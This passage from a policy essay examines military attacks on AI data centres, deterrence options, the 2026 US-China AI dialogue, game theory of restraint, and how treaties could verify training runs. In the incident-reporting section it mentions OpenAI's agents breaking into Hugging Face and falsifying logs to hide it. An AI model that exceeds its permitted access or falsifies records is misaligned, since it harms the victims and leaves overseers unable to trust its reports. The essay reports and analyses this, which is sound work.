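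A customer could recover in a day, but the damage kept the data centre out of full service for months. At the end of April, Amazon had suspended billing in the affected regions and still expected repairs to take several months.

TechRadar claims that the strikes also knocked American warfighting systems offline, but offers no evidence.

The Gulf states condemned Iran, as did the UN Security Council on 11 March, with China and Russia abstaining. They were objecting to the whole bombardment, which also hit airports and energy facilities, and no government seems to have treated the attacks on data centres as worse than the rest. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, the AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. Iran was using data centres as leverage in a war that was not about AI. Karl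 Mueller had anticipated this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noting that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to put pressure on it or weaken its economy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also predicts that data centres will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence about whether attacks could stop an AI project. The data centres hit were mostly running ordinary cloud services, whose customers can run the same program almost anywhere. Training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and a company that lost them would have to find another cluster of that size. It might already have one, but would have to take it away from customers or other research.

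### What an attacker could find and a victim could rebuild

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant because it covers a wide area, gives off heat and needs a power line big enough for a city. But a government could be very confident that a building in Inner Mongolia was a data centre without knowing whether it was being used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. The CIA had the same difficulty in Syria. Israel had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor. An attacker would need similar evidence about an AI project, and would find it in computer files rather than in the shape of the equipment.

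An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's AI programme. The 1991 target list missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme, even though Iraq had a much smaller industrial base than China or the United States. The attacker's task is harder still because each country has several leading AI companies. If OpenAI lost all its data centres but Anthropic was only two months behind, the attack would delay the best American model by two months, and Anthropic would probably hire some of OpenAI's staff.

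An attack can destroy the equipment of a nuclear programme or a data centre without destroying what it has produced. The centrifuges that spent years enriching Iran's uranium no longer exist, but the attackers could neither destroy the uranium nor be sure where it was. An AI developer can store copies of a model's weights in several countries before an attack, so destroying the data centre after training would not destroy the weights. To prevent a model from existing, an attacker would have to strike during training, and even then the developer could resume from a saved copy.

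The chips take longer to replace. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it, but new chips keep arriving as planned. The stock is back at its old level after

*t* = 10 · log₂(1 + *f*) months

If the country loses a fifth of its chips, recovery takes 2.6 months, and if it loses half, just under six months. The country still has fewer chips than it would have had without the attack, but the gap matters less as its stock grows. This assumes the country has buildings and power for the new chips. If the attack also destroyed transformers and cooling equipment, which can take a year or more to replace, the new chips would sit in warehouses.

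Factories are a better target than data centres for anyone who wants a long delay. Osirak was attractive to Israel because Iraq had only one such reactor, and China similarly has only a few factories that can make advanced AI chips. If bombs destroyed them and foreign companies refused to supply new machines, Chinese production might take years to recover. But the chips already in use would keep working, so the attack would do little to stop a project that was months from success. It would also hit the industry that makes China's phones and cars, so it would be hard to present as a limited warning.

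A delay of the kind achieved in Iran would be large compared with the gap between the United States and China in AI. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months. If an American attack set China back a year, the gap would grow to about 18 and a half months, and if a Chinese attack set the United States back a year, China would lead by about five and a half. A nuclear programme has a fixed goal, so an Iraqi bomb that came two years late would have been as destructive as one that came on time, but a year's delay in an AI race can change which country reaches AGI first.

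But the target may respond as Iraq did. If China answered the attack with a bigger, secret programme that progressed 25% faster than before, it would gain three months every year and recover the lost year in four years. An attacker who expects AGI within two years might accept that, but one who expects it in ten would have made the problem worse and would know less about what China was doing. Disagreements about attacking AI projects may therefore be mostly about when AGI will arrive.

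An attack could also target people, as in the killing of scientists in Iran. Mueller lists AI researchers and even investors as possible targets of assassination or threats. Leading laboratories rely on a few thousand people, many of them publicly known. Assassinating them would be murder, and it would probably be less effective than it sounds, because the companies share so much knowledge through hiring and publication. It would be even less effective if AI did most of the research.

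### Rehearsing an American attack

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS recommends that the US government hold an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how it would try to stop a Chinese AGI project. He also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. According to a South China Morning Post article excerpted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said at the report's launch that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need, which sites they would hit and with what weapons, and how likely the strikes would be to cause a general war.

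William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected in the same article that striking data centres for their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Global Times warned that if a country may call another's chip plants and power grids strategic threats, no digital infrastructure will be safe. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and why China would not be equally entitled to bomb American data centres.

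These are mostly objections to an attack, and Stokes himself considers bombing the most dangerous option. An exercise could make an attack less likely. In 1964, studying a strike on China helped persuade American officials not to carry it out. A president who first heard of the option during a crisis, from advisers with only hours to examine it, might be easier to persuade to attack.

The result would depend heavily on what the players believed about AGI, as it did in the exercises described by Predd and colleagues. The organisers would learn little if they simply told players that China was three months from AGI and that strikes would work. A better test would give players intelligence roughly as good as that of August 1964 and let some of the strikes hit ordinary businesses.

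Publicity is the more serious problem. Stokes has already recommended publicly that American officials study an attack. China can't observe their planning, so it would have to guess whether they were studying an attack or preparing one. A secret exercise would avoid some of this problem unless it leaked.

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller instead asks how a country could keep others from attacking its AI projects. He groups the options as protecting, threatening and reassuring. He adds that China may not want to attack. It could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what it needed and try to use the technology better, or it might doubt that the US government could control a private company's AGI.

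Protection includes air defences, decoys, stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise or threat. But the country has to pay in advance, and one neglected weakness can make the rest useless, since the attacker will target it. Mueller adds that defence discourages attacks only if the attacker has something to lose by attacking. In the Gulf strikes, two data centres burned even though the UAE said it had intercepted more than nine in ten of the drones Iran sent in the first days. If a drone costs $50,000 and has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, it does $10 million of damage on average, so sending drones would be worthwhile even against excellent air defences.

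A country can also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack first. Mueller includes this option for completeness, and points out that such an attack between the United States and China could start the war it was meant to prevent.

Threats are cheaper, because both countries already have the armed forces to carry them out. China would have to consider a nuclear response, however unlikely, before firing missiles at American data centres. Small or secret attacks are harder to deter this way. The natural response would be to damage the attacker's AI industry in return, but a state that is losing the race might welcome the trade. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. The United States would have to threaten something else that China values, and China might not believe the Americans would escalate that far over a failed training run.

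A government could make its threat to retaliate more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation, but its rival could then do anything just short of that. It could also put data centres near cities, so that an attack would kill civilians and make retaliation more likely. Supporters of mutual sabotage recommend building them away from cities, which seems much safer for city residents.

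Finally, a country can make its rival less eager to attack by making peace more attractive. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941, whose leaders attacked the United States out of desperation, despite knowing it was much stronger. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race for good might be just as desperate. The United States could share some of the technology, allow joint work between companies or be more open about its plans. Such offers work best when the benefits last only as long as both sides behave. China would judge them by what it already believes about the United States, so a few friendly gestures would not outweigh years of export controls.

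The approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its laboratories and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival to attack. Mueller prefers measures that avoid this conflict. Better methods for tracing cyberattacks, for instance, strengthen threats to retaliate without endangering anyone. Spare capacity is also mostly harmless, because a backup data centre is no use for invading Taiwan, though it would give the United States more compute outside emergencies.

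### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller build on the first approach in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond, so its leaders don't have to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. They want the United States to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards. They don't claim that the strategy would win the race or slow it down.

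The record gives some support to the first half of the argument. Syria had one reactor and lost its programme in a night, while Iran, with several sites and a hidden stockpile, has been much harder to stop. Careem's quick recovery is an example from cloud computing. Resilience also protects against an unidentified attacker and would help after an earthquake.

The strategy's cost is harder to judge. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's critique, says that Frelinger and Mueller call the strategy relatively cheap without showing that it is, and that spare sites, new agencies and stronger buildings would slow innovation. A company that kept a fifth of its chips idle for emergencies would be at a serious disadvantage in a race, but it would lose much less if it used them for work it was willing to interrupt, such as low-priority experiments. The extra buildings and power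 lines would still cost money, and Mueller himself expects private companies to resist such costs unless they are convinced of the danger. Competitors that did not build them would have more money for chips.

The critique also argues that the two researchers contradict themselves by doubting that a state can tell when a rival is close to AGI, while wanting a new intelligence centre to spot threatening uses of AI early enough to counter them. This seems less of a problem than the critique suggests, because an army has to test a new drone swarm or missile defence outdoors, where satellites can observe it, whereas a research breakthrough may exist only on a company's servers. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which an attacker can test in private.

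The most important objection to riding out the transition is that resilience may not be enough if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A country could keep every data centre intact and still fall so far behind that its countermeasures always came too late. The strategy makes sense if followers catch up within months or weapons take years to build. If a few months' lead became permanent, resilience would protect only the leader, and its rival would still have good reason to fear it.

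## The US–China dialogue on superintelligence and proposals for a verified agreement

Bunkers and spare data centres can protect an AI project, but they do not reassure a rival that fears falling behind for good. An agreement might reassure it, if each government could verify that the other was complying. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They set up talks on AI and said humans should stay in charge of military decisions, but they did not limit what either country's laboratories may build.

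### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In May Trump became the first American president to visit China since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The two governments had held such talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Chow reports that former American officials like the idea because Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The chance to learn this justifies attending, but the Chinese delegation may say little because of it.

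Xi visited Washington in September, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

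Who leads the dialogue may matter more than what it is called. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead it as part of their trade talks and had held a first session by the end of September. They know each other and can make deals. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too, and either side might offer safety measures in exchange for something like access to chips.

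Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this promise. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported a more general appeal by Xi to work together and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

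Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets the promise as referring to the Shenzhen summit, so the governments may have meant only the leaders' conversation there.

The two militaries met twice in November, in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in the title, said on 1 December that the United States wanted stability but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

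### What the promises leave undefined

Neither government has said what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States might have had to tell China about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents if Triolo's test applied, but probably not if Chan's did.

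A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious ones. Even that might not be enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they had done.

The channel also depends on somebody answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government that did answer might not believe the caller, because a state that had sabotaged a foreign laboratory could falsely blame a runaway agent. The victim would want to see the agent's records before accepting that explanation, but those records could contain the caller's secrets.

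The promise about military decisions is even vaguer. In one of Bessent's two versions, humans must be involved in any military decision, while the other concerns major actions. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the promise will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

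A person can also be involved without having much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve each of a hundred targets is involved in every decision, but will probably approve them all. Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons was narrower, but it was clear about which decision it covered.

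Trump's position on AI rules is unclear. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). He does not oppose all arms control, since in September he argued for nuclear negotiations with both Russia and China, according to the White House statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Perhaps he objects to an international regulator but not to an agreement with Xi.

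China wants more coordination, with the United Nations in a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Each country's position fits its interests. As the leader, the United States has the most to lose from rules that slow everyone down, while such rules might let China catch up.

### When restraint is rational

A simple game shows when a government should hold back from racing to superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing.

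| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. A state should hold back only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. Either restraint or a race is therefore stable once both states expect it. Talks can help because each state only has to convince the other of its intentions.

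If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is always more than 4*p*, so the state races whatever it expects the other to do, even though both states would prefer 4 each to 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier discussion of automated research. Trump seems to see the contest this way, since he said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". One such state is enough to cause a race, because if China values racing alone at only 3 but knows that the United States will always race, China should race too.

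Inspections can change this. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the honest state to resume racing, and both states then get 2. Cheating on a state that keeps the agreement is then worth 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* exceeds one-third. The honest state also risks less, because it gets 2 instead of 0 whenever the inspectors succeed. If they catch half of all violations in time, a state should hold back when *p* is above two-thirds, as in the first game. If they catch 90% in time, *p* only has to be above about 11%. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, provided they catch enough of the others in time.

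Fear of losing control of AI can also change the payoffs. If each state thinks that any race has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3, and the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1.2. Holding back is then better if *p* exceeds about 55%, even without inspectors. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the dialogue is to start discussing how each country sees the risks. If those discussions convinced both governments that a race was dangerous, they would have much less reason to cheat.

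The United States and China hardly need to trust each other on some subjects. For example, Bessent has suggested discussing how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. Each government is better off if its own companies don't help terrorists, whatever the other government does.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her case for a faster, more open race on the security dilemma. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own forces, which frightens the rival in turn. She blames this uncertainty for the repeated US–Soviet crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. She thinks a similar period of crises over AI would be shorter if the race were quick and governments could see each other's test results and the scale of each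 other's training. Once AGI arrived, it might even prevent wars by helping leaders predict how a blockade or sanctions would escalate.

Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He points out that companies sometimes used to keep a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks to test one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Such shortcuts become far more dangerous if AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. Companies do not always give in to competitive pressure, though, as OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack showed.

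Part of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could shorten the period of suspicion by many years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That may be too early, given how often people still had to help OpenAI's agents in 2026. But even if AGI is five years away, a faster race could shorten the period of suspicion by far less than Kreps assumes.

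Automated research is a bigger problem for Kreps's argument. The faster research runs, the sooner a government's information about its rival goes out of date. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed that companies also have more to hide as their methods improve. Kreps admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't.

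Brundage seems right that more speed would add to the danger, and Kreps seems right that secrecy would too. Their practical advice is fairly similar. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, while Brundage wants safety and security standards that states can verify worldwide.

### What inspectors would have to check

A modest agreement could require each country to warn the other of large training runs without limiting them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines that the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country had, where they were and what they were doing.

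New chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few plants make advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number before it left and later look for the chip at a declared data centre. Location checks built into the chips could reduce the number of visits. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones.

Electricity use can reveal large undeclared sites. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 140 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, less than a supermarket. Even at a large site, electricity use does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

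Inspectors need records of what a developer's chips have done. The developer could save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a machine that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, a random check of 30 intervals would expose it about 96% of the time. The trusted machine would have to keep the training data and the model from leaking to the other side.

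This method shows whether a declared run was reported accurately, but it cannot find an undeclared one. The inspectors would therefore also compare each site's available chip-hours with the chip-hours used by its declared work. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so if the declared work accounts for only 150,000, the owner would have to explain the other 90,000.

If the explanation was unconvincing, inspectors could ask to visit. Under managed access, the host shows them enough to settle the question and covers up whatever is irrelevant. Visiting sites at random would be slow. If a country had 300 large data centres and cheated at one, inspectors would have to visit 100 a year for a one-in-three chance of finding it, roughly the minimum needed in the game. They would do much better if they could use chip counts and electricity records to decide where to look.

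The number of inspections might be the hardest thing to agree on. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect sites itself, while Moscow feared spying. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it could accept, and Daley stresses that neither number came from a scientific calculation.

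The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. The treaty they signed in the summer of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and leave out small experiments. Much of the progress from automated research may come from those experiments, so the agreement could also let both countries continue much of the work it was meant to limit.

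Daley warns that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better AI could find more signs of cheating in the same records, but it could also extract more secrets from them, so governments would want to hand over less. Opponents at home would then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections. He also accepts that a leading country that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to join, because early warning would mainly help the other side.

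### The dead zone and the cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in an arms control "dead zone", where checking military systems would expose too many secrets. A state can let inspectors count its missiles without showing them much else, but military and civilian AI are too alike for such limited inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI recognisable before trying to limit it. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military systems, such as special hardware, safety procedures or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and members could exclude outsiders from valuable markets.

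This would suit a promise like the one Bessent described. If inspectors could tell which systems were military, they could at least ask how humans controlled them. But an army that wanted to cheat could use an ordinary commercial model without the watermark. The cartel would also do little about automated AI research. An agent that improves training methods is not clearly military or civilian, and the better model it produces could serve both purposes.

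### How verification could become impossible

Governments that delay an agreement may lose the ability to verify one. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett considers four of them reversible, such as a government's refusal to accept inspectors. He considers six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can count them, and five almost impossible to reverse. Those five all involve better algorithms or dangerous models that already exist.

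Better algorithms are a problem because inspectors can only watch large clusters. Barnett starts from a draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s to a monitored site. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to reach the training limit, so the treaty would be fairly safe at first. But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. After two years at the slowest rate, the hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in about 200 days. After one year at the fastest rate, it would need about a month.

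Developers might also link many small clusters over the internet, a method called distributed training. Inspectors could respond by lowering the permitted size of a cluster or limiting its memory, and internet providers could look for suspicious traffic. Because each response would affect more ordinary businesses, the draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training. Barnett thinks governments could check this partly by tracking and interviewing researchers, since few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

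Training a dangerous model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the model has been trained, a government could delete it and still be unable to prove it had done so, because developers make many copies during training and the weights are easy to move. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run the model. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let its rival confirm that they had no power, though it would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

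Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophic one. If METR is right that AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's progress, some existing models could already meet that definition. The window may therefore be closing faster than his list suggests, and an agreement to monitor only training would come too late to contain those models. He would probably reply that a model that needs human direction is still much less dangerous than one that can do the research alone.

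He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. The same argument could justify almost any precaution, so we should judge his proposals by their cost. Tracking new chips and funding research into monitoring would cost governments little, even if they never wanted a treaty.

Some current policies make a later agreement harder. Barnett would rather have companies rent chips in large data centres than buy them, because large sites are easier to watch. The American rule of November 2026 discourages Chinese companies from renting and gives them more reason to buy chips made in China, where the United States cannot count them. Controls on chipmaking machines fit his advice better, because they keep the number of advanced factories small.

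### Two designs for an agreement

In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a plan meant to let the United States and its allies lead the race safely, whereas MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop it. He named the plan after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision.

| | MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Chips for Peace (2024) |
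|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | A coalition led by the United States and China, which other states can join | The United States and allies that control the chip supply chain |
| What is limited | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, and research that would undermine these limits | Unsafe development and use of frontier AI in member states, and access to chips for states outside the group |
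| Who enforces it | International inspectors and the member states, which may use sanctions, sabotage or force | Each member's own regulators, with joint controls on chip exports |

The draft treaty would bar companies from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, which used roughly three times the permitted computing power. People could keep using existing models. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would fight the treaty, and the United States would have to give up its lead. In return, the treaty would protect both governments from a rival's superintelligence and from their own. That is a reasonable trade for a leader who believes superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe, but Trump has called AI "almost completely good".

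Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that enemies can accept intrusive checks, since Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear bases despite deep distrust. But those treaties left both sides with thousands of warheads. A country that gave up its AI lead under MIRI's treaty would have no comparable reserve if the other side cheated.

O'Keefe asks less of the United States. Members of the proposed coalition would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Sharing the benefits gives smaller countries a reason to join, which the AI diffusion rule failed to do when it capped their chip purchases. But recipients could misuse the technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.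 The coalition could reduce this risk by offering revocable cloud access to models instead of giving away the weights.

The main weakness of Chips for Peace is that the coalition, which could start without China's consent, would still be racing against China. Companies that obeyed strict safety rules might fall behind Chinese ones that didn't, and the coalition's power over outsiders would shrink as Huawei made more chips. MIRI's design addresses this problem directly, but it cannot begin until both the US and Chinese governments want it.

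Either design would need a reliable count of chips and data centres, and the dialogue that Bessent and He lead could start on one now. Barnett suggests that the two governments exchange the locations of their major AI data centres. Satellite images already show most of these, so neither side would reveal much, and each could easily check whether the other's list was honest by comparing it with its own images.
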